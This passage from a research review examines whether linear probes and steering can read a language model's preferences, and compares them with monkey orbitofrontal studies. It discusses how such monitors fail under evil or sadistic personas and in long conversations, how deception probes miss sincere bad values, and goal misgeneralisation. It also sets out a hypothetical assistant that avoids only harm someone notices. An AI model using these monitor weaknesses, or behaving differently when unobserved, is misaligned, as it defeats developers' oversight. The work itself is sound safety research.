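"Good" can describe a kind act, a well-formed sentence or a bargain. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They examined the models' behaviour and activations and found many cases in which moral value influenced judgements of grammar and economic worth more than it does in people. Removing the activation directions associated with morality corrected this.

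This is a problem for anyone training a probe on one kind of value. A probe fitted to prices might partly read moral approval and so overestimate the price of anything the model associates with virtue. A common currency would help a chooser compare goods, but this mixing is a mistake, because whether an act is kind should not affect whether the sentence describing it is grammatical.

A general signal for good and bad can affect what a model chooses. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tested this with two "zones" that had no meaning of their own. The researchers steered the model with a positive or negative pattern of activation in connection with one zone, switched the steering off, and then had the model choose between the zones. The steering changed what the model wrote about each zone, and those words affected its later choice. But the choice also shifted when the visible text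 was identical in every condition and only the stored activations from earlier in the conversation differed. Stronger steering produced a larger shift.

The effect was almost absent in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. It emerged during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The experiment provides better causal evidence than a probe can, because the researchers added the signal and the model's choice changed. However, the model's choices may depend on something else when no signal is added.

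According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that generalise across contexts. The representations differ mainly along two scales, roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. Steering the model along these representations changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

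That steering shows that the representations can influence preferences, but it doesn't show that they encode them. A person's mood can affect what she buys without containing any information about what each item is worth to her. Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and the first kind overlapped with directions extracted from stories about third parties. Someone who decoded "fear" from the model without checking whose emotion it represented could be reading the emotional state of a frightened user or a character in a story.

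### Pain in the first layer

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied a game in which Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would cause a momentary feeling of pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model was told to maximise its points, but it almost never chose 3 when the prompt said this would cause pain, and it often gave up a point for the promised pleasure.

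A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two of the model's 42 layers. But the prompts differ by the words "pain" and "pleasure", and by the end of the first layer, the last position in the prompt has already received information from earlier words. A trace of either word is enough for the probe to tell the prompts apart, so it would succeed even if the model did nothing further with that information.

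The test was also too easy, because Bianco and Shiller scored their linear probe on the same prompts they had used to fit it. The templates they describe produce 18 prompts about pain and 18 about pleasure, while each set of activations contains thousands of numbers. As with the snack scans, a linear probe with so many inputs and so few prompts can fit almost any labels perfectly. Bianco and Shiller say the result shows only that the information is accessible within this set of prompts.

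They compared the probe with a classifier that only counted words and word pairs. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The word counter scored 0.259, which they treated as 0.741 by reversing its predictions. But counting the word "pain" would separate the groups perfectly, so the real baseline is probably 1, the same as the probe's score.

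Bianco and Shiller also steered the model by pushing its layer 15 activations along the line from their average for pain prompts to their average for pleasure prompts. Without steering, the model's average preference for 2 over 3 corresponds to choosing 2 about 78% of the time when those are the only options. The strongest push towards pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and in layer 13 the effect was reversed. Replacing the layer 15 activations with the average for pain or for pleasure changed nothing. The direction separates the prompts perfectly, but steering along it had only modest and inconsistent effects on the choice.

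### A 95% that became 65%

Some probes predict what people prefer, and these are easily mistaken for readings of what a model prefers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used conversations in which a person had chosen the better of two replies. It tested whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers four times for each word or piece of a word, reveal which reply the person chose. The model made no choices. A probe could succeed because the model represents human preferences accurately, whether or not it shares them.

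The first version of the paper reported that a nonlinear evaluator identified the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. The third version withdraws this and the other main figures.

| Method | First version | Corrected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% | It favoured whichever reply came first, and the preferred reply always came first |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | The test data included mirror images of the training data |
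| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | A reply's partner, with the opposite label, was often in the training data |

When Kirin put the preferred reply second instead of first, the evaluator's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Three-quarters of the time, it picked whichever reply came first in both orders. The corrected figure averages the evaluator's scores over the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their questions.

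The linear probe's problem came from using each pair twice, once as the preferred reply minus the rejected one and once as the reverse. If one version is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that has memorised the first automatically gets the second right. The probe on single replies failed for a related reason. Two replies to the same request produce similar activations, so the probe tended to give a test reply the label it had learned for its partner, which was always the opposite label. Its accuracy of 21.75% was far below chance and should have been a warning, as should the word counter's 0.259 in the pain study. Kirin's first version instead took the low accuracy as evidence that the model stores preferences as comparisons between replies.

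The second version introduced an error in the other direction. The software cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made the two inputs identical in about 8% of the test pairs, and the scoring counted each of these pairs as a mistake, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy by four to five points.

In the corrected results, the linear probe beats a rule based on reply length and activation size by 8.6 points, which is a weak but real effect. Kirin did not try an intervention, so the results don't show that the model uses this information when it writes its own replies.

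Training can also change how easily a probe reads human preferences without a matching change in how well the model behaves. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six methods that teach a model to produce preferred replies, then fitted linear probes to the difference between preferred and rejected replies. On a Llama model, the probes did worse after direct preference optimisation, although the model's average conversation score rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45. They did best after KTO, although the conversation score was almost unchanged at 6.31. A developer who used probe accuracy to judge how well a model had absorbed human preferences would therefore have ranked these two methods in the wrong order, at least by this score. The study also used each pair of replies twice, so its probe results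 are reliable only if both copies were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data.

### What a linear probe cannot tell about a comparison

Kirin's first version claimed that preference exists in the comparison between replies and not in each reply separately. Hayden and Niv suspect something similar of many signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. A linear probe cannot test this claim. If *a* and *b* are the activations for two replies and *w* is the probe's list of weights, then

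w · (a − b) = w · a − w · b

Applying a linear probe to the difference between two replies gives the same result as scoring each reply separately and subtracting one score from the other. A probe trained on differences therefore always implies a separate value for every reply, whether or not the network holds one. Kirin trained one linear probe on differences and another on single replies. They scored 61.5% and 60.8% at ranking the same pairs, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

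The equation also prevents such a probe from predicting all the choices of someone whose preferences are circular. If the probe scores a above b and b above c, then w · (a − b) and w · (b − c) are both positive. Their sum is w · (a − c), so the probe must also score a above c. When three choices form a circle, as they did for the person comparing flats by rent and size, the probe gets at most two of them right.

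A nonlinear network that reads both options together can get all three right, for example by using the product of their activations. Kirin compared such a network with one that scores each reply separately. The first identified the preferred reply in 65.6% of pairs and the second in 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0 to 1.4 points, which Kirin counted as unresolved under a rule he had set in advance. The model that produced the activations also processed each reply in a separate run, so it could not compare the two.

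*Utility Engineering* presented pairs from its 500 outcomes in a single prompt, so models could compare the two options directly. Fewer than 1% of the largest models' triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), so giving each outcome its own score predicts their choices with little loss. But a model could choose just as consistently by comparing options feature by feature instead of scoring each one, as long as its rule never produced circular preferences.

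## Does one preference signal hold across a language model's personas and conversations?

Most of the probes in the last section read a model only in its default assistant role. But a few sentences at the start of a prompt can make the same model answer as a mathematician or a sadist, and a long conversation can lead it into a character nobody asked for. Suppose a developer trains a probe on the assistant's choices and uses it to raise an alarm if the model starts to prefer things it shouldn't. The developer most needs the alarm when the model has left its usual role, but the probe wasn't trained on data from other roles.

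### The signal in the default assistant

Gilg and colleagues inferred utilities from a model's choices between tasks and fitted linear probes to them. They studied two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. In a harder test, they trained the probe on 13 topics and applied it to a fourteenth, and the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

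A correlation is easier to judge as a rate of correct guesses. If predictions and utilities are jointly normal, a probe with correlation *r* puts a random pair of tasks in the right order with probability

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.83 gives 81%, and 0.94 gives 89%. Predicting individual choices is harder because a model doesn't always choose the same way. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted 77% of Gemma's choices.

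Some of this accuracy could come from recognising types of task, since Gemma tends to choose maths and fiction and avoid harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues compared the models' own activations with a text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers and makes no choices. The activations gave better predictions, and their advantage was larger on new topics. For new topics, the earlier write-up reports 0.35 for a small encoder, 0.63 for Gemma before its training as an assistant, and 0.82 for the finished Gemma. After a commenter objected that the small encoder was an unfair comparison, a much larger one came close to 0.63. A good description of the text therefore accounts for much of the signal, but not all of it.

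Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing the prompt. When a prompt said that the model hated cheese, the probe's score for a maths problem about cheese changed along with the model's choices. Across tests of this kind, the two changes correlated at 0.86 to 0.88. In another test, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence expressed either fascination or boredom with a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's score rose most for the one on that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so the mention alone cannot explain the difference. A monitor fitted on the default assistant can apparently follow modest changes in its tastes.

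### Pushing on the signal

To test whether the signal affects choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, then pushed its activations along the probe's direction at the words of one task and in the opposite direction at the words of the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time under the strongest push for it. The researchers chose the maximum strength after seeing results for the same 150 pairs, so these two figures are exploratory, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it.

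In the earlier write-up, pushing along a direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62 layers, close to where the probe predicts best, moved choices by only about 17 points. The later experiments found that pushing works best between layers 17 and 26. Another experiment suggests why. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run, and pasted them into the other. Pasting a single layer between 28 and 34 flipped more than half of Gemma's choices, but pasting one from layer 35 onwards flipped almost none, although a probe can read preferences well beyond that point. The later layers seem to keep a record of a decision that has already taken effect, so a monitor can read it there, but editing it would change almost no choices.

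The pasted activations also carried more than a preference for a task. Pasting activations from all the layers flipped about 84% of choices between the original two tasks. It still flipped about 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, presumably because part of the signal represented "the task in this position".

Steering failed on Qwen. Its probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing in choices at any of six layers was 6 points. Pushes up to 40 times as strong moved choices by at most 17 points. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its internal subnetworks, and this may weaken a push at a single layer. A developer who monitors Qwen therefore has only correlational evidence that the probe reads something the model uses to choose.

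Even in Gemma, the signal isn't necessary for choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction disrupted choices more, leaving between 75% and 96% unchanged. They suggest that Gemma's choices also depend on many other directions, although removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change. If they are right, the model's choices could shift through those other directions while the monitor's reading stayed normal.

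Other directions can also predict Gemma's preferences. The researchers removed the first probe's direction, fitted a new probe to the remainder, and repeated this several times. The later probes did almost as well as the first on tasks like those in the training data, but only the first did well on held-out topics. A developer who tested monitors only on familiar kinds of task could therefore easily pick a bad one. Yet the second direction tracked preferences under 20 new prompts almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58, so some of what a persona changes lies outside the direction that the monitor reads.

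### A character set by a prompt

Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six characters, each described in a paragraph, and measured its preferences over the tasks again for each one. The characters included a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and Aura, a chatbot that claims to have experiences. Only the preferences of the evil character, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, correlated negatively with the assistant's (−0.15).

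In the default assistant, the probe scored harmful requests lower than harmless rewrites of them. Under the evil prompt, this order clearly reversed only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of a reply that the researchers had supplied. When the probe read the end of the user's request in Gemma, or either position in Qwen, the gap shrank but harmful requests still scored lower.

The reversal correctly reflects the evil character's preference for harmful tasks, but it would badly mislead a developer who treated a high score as a sign that a task was safe. An alarm that went off only when the preference signal reversed would miss the evil character in Qwen, and one that went off whenever the gap shrank would also go off for Aura, whose preferences are mostly harmless.

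The gap between a probe's readings for two tasks can shrink when the real preference has reversed. In a made-up example, the assistant values a maths problem at 2 and a phishing email at −3, while the evil character values them at −1 and 3. If the probe's reading is 70% the assistant's value and 30% the current character's, the readings are 1.1 for the maths problem and −1.2 for the phishing email. The monitor would show a weaker preference for maths, although the character strongly prefers phishing.

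Something like this mixture appears in the data. Across 30 pairings of characters other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the preferences of the character it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the character it was tested on. A monitor fitted on the assistant will probably make the same error and overestimate how closely a new character's preferences match the assistant's. This error is dangerous because the monitor could miss the preferences that differ.

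The assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's true utilities. This is better than the −0.15 from assuming that the character shared the assistant's preferences, but the probe put only 58% of pairs in the right order. The result may also depend on details of the method. The earlier write-up tested the same character with a probe from a neighbouring layer and a different position in the prompt, and reported −0.16.

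The probe does not seem to reflect a constant assistant beneath whatever character the model plays. Gilg and colleagues tested this by checking whose preferences the probe's predictions resembled, after accounting for the character used in training and the one the model was currently playing. The assistant ranked second, behind the mathematician and about level with Aura and the power-seeking strategist.

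A probe's accuracy on its own character doesn't indicate how well it transfers to others. The slacker's probe predicted its own character best and the others worst, while the probe for a contrarian character did the reverse. Training on more characters improved transfer. The average correlation on other characters rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four, with 2,000 training tasks in every case. In the earlier write-up, a probe trained on a villain reached 0.68 on the sadist, whose preferences the assistant's probe had mispredicted. A developer could therefore improve a monitor by training it on the choices the model makes while playing bad characters, provided that the characters the model might later adopt resemble them.

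In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but in a later one they claim only that some preference information transfers. Steering transfers better than reading, since the assistant's direction controlled Gemma's choices under every character they tested. However, the effect of steering depends on the character. In open-ended replies, steering towards liking raised ratings of how evil the replies were from 3.1 to 4.9 under the evil prompt, but left the assistant at 1.0, the bottom of the scale. A developer who used this direction to make an assistant more willing to help would also make the evil character more willing to do harm.

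### A character set by training

Further training can also give a model a new character by changing its weights. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,485 examples, half sadistic and half bad medical or financial advice. The retrained model usually chose harmful tasks over harmless ones but lost little general ability. A probe fitted to the original assistant could not read the retrained model's preferences, or vice versa.

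| Model | Probe fitted on | Tested on | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Assistant | Assistant, new tasks | 0.87 | 84% |
| Gemma | Assistant | Evil character, set by a prompt | 0.24 | 58% |
| Llama | Assistant | Misaligned character, set by training | 0.25 | 58% |
| Qwen | Assistant | Sadist, set by training | −0.10 | 47% |
| Qwen | Sadist | Assistant | 0.05 | 52% |

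The Llama result suggests that a probe can still work after a model is trained further. Gilg and colleagues tested a small Llama model and eleven versions of it that other researchers had trained to have different characters. The probe fitted to the original model predicted every version's preferences better than the original model's own preferences did. But Gilg and colleagues reported results from the best layer for each character, and finding that layer requires the character's real choices, which a monitor wouldn't have.

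The difference between Qwen and Llama could come from model size, design or training. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress different characters' preferences into a shared space, which larger models don't need to do. If so, monitors would be less robust on large models than in tests on small ones. The sadist's preferences also came from runs that included a sadistic prompt, so the test changed both the prompt and the weights.

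Truth probes seem to hold up somewhat better after training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a test with 30 characters, each trained into a separate copy of the same model. The researchers fitted one truth probe to the original model and one to each copy, then applied both kinds to the same 14,400 statements. Training lowered the average score by 0.35 on the original probe and by 0.29 on the copy's own probe, so the old probe detected the change about as well as the new ones. But replacing the old probe with a new one lowered the average by 0.40, more than training did, so a monitor that raises an alarm below a fixed score would need a new threshold with each new probe.

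### A conversation that reverses the reading

A model can also change its role without being instructed to. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to Gemma to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then tracked the probes' scores over a conversation. For each question, they calculated a margin, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −3, the margin is 6. If the scores later become −2 and 2, the margin is −4, and the probe now classifies the wrong answer as factual.

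They first told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer everything in reverse. After a few exchanges the margin was negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, but this test cannot show that the model's ethics changed, because the probes may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which usually matches the true or ethical one.

To rule this out for facts, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so the probe had to learn a direction that held whichever answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed one conversation in which a model came to claim consciousness and another in which a model described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the subject of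 each conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% before the chakra conversation to zero afterwards, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

The probe's readings therefore changed along with the model's answers, so the probe can't serve as an independent check on those answers. Such a check has to disagree with the model when the model is wrong. A developer who tested the probe mid-conversation with general questions would find that it worked well, even while it gave wrong readings on the subject under discussion.

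Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When they replayed a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect. Adding a turn where the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings on chakras part of the way back. Gemma's representations changed even though most of these conversations came from other models or scripts. The effect was weaker in a smaller Gemma and nearly absent in the smallest, so it may grow with model size.

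The effect of steering could also reverse. A direction that pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the conversation about chakras, though not after the one about consciousness. A correction that a developer had tested on short prompts might therefore have the opposite of its intended effect in a long conversation.

The study covered few conversations, and its main results concern facts, not preferences. Nobody has yet followed Gilg and colleagues' preference probe through a long conversation of this kind. But in their tests, prompting Gemma to be a compulsive liar reversed how the probe scored true and false claims, even though they had trained the probe only on choices between tasks. A preference probe's scores can evidently change with the model's role, much as a truth probe's do.

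### Probes that learn the wrong thing

Later work on lie detectors traces some of these failures to the data used to train the probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a helpful assistant and some as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the character believes it, because a false answer may mislead the user either way.

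In the first version of the researchers' data, all the false answers came with a character's prompt and all the true ones with the assistant's, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, they also placed true and false answers under the character's prompt, and many of the eight published probes they tested failed.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asked the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct number appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A probe that scored the wrong number higher was tracking whether the answer followed instructions. The other two tested whether a probe tracked how likely the model was to produce an answer, or what the current character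 believed. Every published probe failed at least one test. The researchers' own probe, trained on simple facts with some answers that broke the instructions, passed all three and did best overall.

A developer could treat preferences the same way. The assistant usually likes tasks that are harmless, that it has been trained to do and that its instructions favour, so a probe trained only on the assistant could be detecting any of these properties instead of preference. Training the probe on cases where preference conflicts with them would force it to separate them, but the training data can't cover every case. For example, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes can miss a model that sincerely holds bad values, because what it says doesn't conflict with what it believes.

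### Compared with the monkeys

Probes transfer between Gemma's characters with an average correlation of about 0.44, which suggests that the characters' code for preference is partly shared. Transfer is a better measure of this than the angle between probes, because probes with very different weights can make similar predictions. The characters' probes have an average cosine of 0.09, or an angle of about 85°, but leaving out one of the five sources of tasks turned Gemma's probe by as much as 45°, even though the character was the same and the utilities barely changed. The angle between probes also can't be compared with the 77° turn of the value axis in the orbitofrontal cortex of Elston and Wallis's monkeys when the task changed state. The monkeys' angle describes how brain activity moved as value rose, whereas Gemma's describes the weights of the probes.

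Several failures look alike in brains and language models. In both, a decoder that is accurate in one context does much worse in another, and training on several contexts helps. Elston and Wallis attribute the turned axis to conflict, and the evil character, whose preferences conflict most with the assistant's, was also among the hardest to read. Removing the preference direction did not disrupt Gemma's choices, although pushing along it controlled them. Similarly, rats kept choosing with their OFC silenced, while electrical current in the same region biased monkeys' choices.

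The monkeys showed no equivalent of a reversed reading. In the earlier example, a turn of 77° cut a decoder's accuracy from 84% to 59%. A complete reversal would cut it to 16%, so the decoder would usually be wrong, with the same confidence as before. A developer can notice when a monitor's readings turn to noise, but a reversal is harder to notice because the readings stay clear.

The monkeys also wanted juice in both states. A prompt or further training can change a language model's goals more thoroughly than any of the brain experiments changed an animal's. The closest case is the monkey that had drunk its fill of one juice, whose OFC cells tracked the change in its preferences.

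Elston and Wallis's task had only two states, and activity in the monkey's hippocampus indicated which one applied before the choice began. A language model has no fixed set of personas, but its activations may contain a similar signal. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) draws on earlier work that found a direction in models' activations that tracks how strongly they are acting as their default assistant. Its central hypothesis is that probes aimed at such persona states will generalise better than probes trained directly on a dataset's activations. A developer might also use that direction to detect when the model has left the role on which the monitor was trained, and so when to stop trusting the monitor.

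## Which parts of the brain precedent carry over to artificial networks?

An experimenter has far more control over a language model than over a monkey. Neuroscientists can record almost every neuron at once only in zebrafish and a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI systems safer. In mice, one group has imaged up to a million neurons at once, which is still a small part of the brain. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit at once.

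Brain recordings are also noisy. In the earlier example of pooled cells, a single cell had a d′ of 0.2. Averaging its response over 25 identical trials would raise this to 1, but the monkey gets juice on every trial and might want it less by the end. A language model starts each test with no memory of the last one and gives practically the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so measurement noise doesn't explain a probe's errors.

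Interventions are also more precise in artificial networks. A current in the OFC excites whatever cells lie near the electrode, while Gilg and colleagues could push Gemma's activations along one chosen direction without changing the others. Contexts are easier to create, too. Elston and Wallis had to train monkeys on each state of their task, whereas a paragraph of text was enough to give Gemma a new character.

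Brains may be easier to study than artificial networks in some ways. Mineault and colleagues note that artificial networks seem to represent information in a more densely entangled way than brains do, and that similarly tuned cells in the cortex often lie close together, which may make brains easier to interpret. Evolution also conserves brain structure, so a finding in monkeys is some evidence about people. Language models have no such shared ancestry, so a finding in one may not hold in another. For example, steering controlled Gemma's choices but barely changed Qwen's.

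### Why an animal might need one scale

An animal has one body and limited time, so if water is in one place, food is in another, and a predator is near both, it has to weigh thirst against hunger and danger. The right balance keeps changing, because water loses its appeal as the animal drinks. Mineault and colleagues describe reward in the brain as having many components, each of which can fall as the animal satisfies a need. Valuing everything on a common scale would be a good way to handle these conflicts, even if Hayden and Niv are right that animals often manage without one.

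The usual training of a language model on preferences creates no such conflict, because it teaches the model which of several replies to the same request is better. Suppose two poems for one request earn rewards of 1 and 3, and two proofs for another earn 2 and 4. Adding 100 to the rewards of both proofs would not change which poem or which proof is better, so the ideal model would behave as before. This training therefore does not determine whether a good proof is worth more to the model than a good poem.

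Yet Mazeika et al. and Gilg et al. found fairly consistent value scales when they made models choose between outcomes or tasks. The models may have learned these scales from human writing, in which people often weigh unlike things against each other. But a scale learned this way need not guide what a model does when nobody asks it to choose. An agent that had to divide a fixed budget of time or money among several jobs would face trade-offs more like an animal's, and would be more likely to develop a scale that guides its behavior.

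### Training without values

A network can also learn to act well without estimating the value of anything. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust an actor directly. Suppose an actor keeps a score for each of two actions, A and B, and turns the gap between the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. After each action, the training rule raises that action's score by

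reward × (1 − p)

where p was the probability of taking it, and lowers the other score by the same amount. If A earns 1, B earns 0 and the scores start equal, taking A once raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and taking it again raises it to 82%. Taking B changes nothing.

The gap between the scores grows as long as training continues. If the steps are small, its average size depends on the reward difference multiplied by the amount of training. Training on a difference of 0.1 for ten times as long therefore produces the same actor as training on a difference of 1. Reading this actor's scores perfectly would reveal which action it favours, but not how much better that action was. As in Hayden and Niv's example with four amounts of juice, good behaviour doesn't require stored values.

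According to Moneta and colleagues, networks that learn a policy sometimes produce value estimates as well as action probabilities. Many systems train a critic, which estimates value, alongside the actor, which chooses actions, because comparing each reward with an estimate makes learning less erratic. The actor doesn't need the critic after training, so developers normally leave the critic out of the deployed system. If the two shared layers during training, those layers may still carry traces of the critic's estimates, but the deployed system no longer outputs them.

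Other designs do keep values. A deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, outputs an estimated value for each possible action, so an observer can read them without a decoder. AlphaZero, a chess program, estimates how good positions are and uses those estimates to search for moves while it plays. Even in networks like these, the late layers represent other information alongside value. Moneta and colleagues describe a study in which AlphaZero's late layers also represented whether a player was in check. In another network, which learned a spatial task, good performance was associated with the emergence of units selective for value, but these made up only 10% to 50% of the units.

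Keeping the critic wouldn't guarantee a correct reading of the system's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines CoinRun, a game in which a character runs right past obstacles to reach a coin. In new levels, the actor went as far right as possible, even when that meant passing a wall. The critic gave its highest values when the character was touching a wall it had not yet passed. Someone who read only the critic would have concluded that the system's goal was to stay at the wall.

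Language models offer another route, because their developers often penalise them for moving too far from the model they started as. With the usual form of this penalty, the ideal policy satisfies

reward of a reply = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + c

where β is the strength of the penalty and c is a constant that differs for each request. If training triples the probability of one reply and halves that of another, their rewards differed by β × ln 6, or about 1.8β. An observer with both models could therefore estimate the rewards without a critic. In practice, training stops short of the ideal policy, so the estimate would be rough. It would also come entirely from how likely the models are to give each reply, which is behaviour, so it could not show a preference that behaviour hides.

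### The problem of labels

A probe fitted to a model's choices has the same weakness. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to avoid causing harm, but training has taught it to avoid only harm that someone notices. The assistant scores each option as

value = benefit − 3 × noticed harm

where noticed harm is 1 if someone notices the harm and 0 otherwise. In every choice the developer has recorded, people noticed whatever harm there was, so the assistant behaved exactly as she intended.

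She fits a linear probe with separate weights for harm and noticed harm. Because the two always went together in her data, any pair of weights that adds up to −3 fits the data perfectly. The table shows three such probes applied to a new choice. One option has a benefit of 2 but causes harm that nobody will notice, and the other has a benefit of 1 and no harm. The assistant itself scores these options 2 and 1, so by the Bradley–Terry formula it takes the harmful one 73% of the time.

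| Weight on harm | Weight on noticed harm | Score of harmful option | Score of harmless option | Predicted chance of harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 12% |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| 0 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The probe with all its weight on harm matches what the developer intended, so it would wrongly reassure her. The probe with all its weight on noticed harm would show her the error. A fitting method that penalises the squares of the weights would split the weight evenly between the two, and the resulting probe predicts that the assistant will usually behave well. Recorded choices about unnoticed harm would show which probe is right, but they would also show the error directly, so she would not need a probe to find it.

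A probe like this can therefore reveal a value error only when its reading is correct and differs from what the observed behaviour suggests. If errors are rare, most of the differing readings will be wrong. Suppose 1% of situations involve a value error, and the probe's reading differs from what the behaviour suggests in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. Then only about 7% of the differing readings would come from situations with a value error.

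The developer can do better by using the control over a network that a neuroscientist lacks over a brain. She could take a familiar case of harm, suppress the activations that represent "someone will notice", leave the representation of harm alone, and see whether the assistant now takes the harmful option. If it does, she has evidence of the error without having found a natural case of unnoticed harm. But she has to think of the distinction between harm and someone noticing it first. The altered activations might also put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce, so its choice might not match the one it would make when harm actually goes unnoticed.

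Before training ends, she could also look for cases that separate the two explanations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a stand-in goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that this can happen when training approximately maximises average reward. If one training level in a thousand separates the goals, and each level gives at most 1 point, failing that level lowers the average reward by at most 0.001 points.

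The proposed remedy is to minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the system gets, so a level that the system fails matters a great deal even if it is rare. In experiments with simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Like von Klinski and colleagues' datasets for truth probes, this remedy needs some cases in which the two explanations predict different results.

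### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true values of a commercial chatbot, so nobody can check whether a reading of them is correct. Researchers can instead test their methods on networks whose goals they already know or have planted. In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

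Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A model that used three distances, including the one from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that the network had more than one goal, and that the maze determined which one it pursued.

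They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which had 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. By eye, they found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. To check this, they replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze.

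Mini and colleagues read and steered a goal that nobody wrote into the network, but they missed part of the mechanism. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. Subtracting a vector that represented the presence of cheese made the network less likely to seek it, but adding the vector had no effect.

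The channels also encoded where the cheese was, but not how strongly the network pursued it. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network ignored that location, as it often did when real cheese was there. A person who found these channels without watching the network move could have identified a possible goal but not how it ranked against the corner, which is what matters for a value reading.

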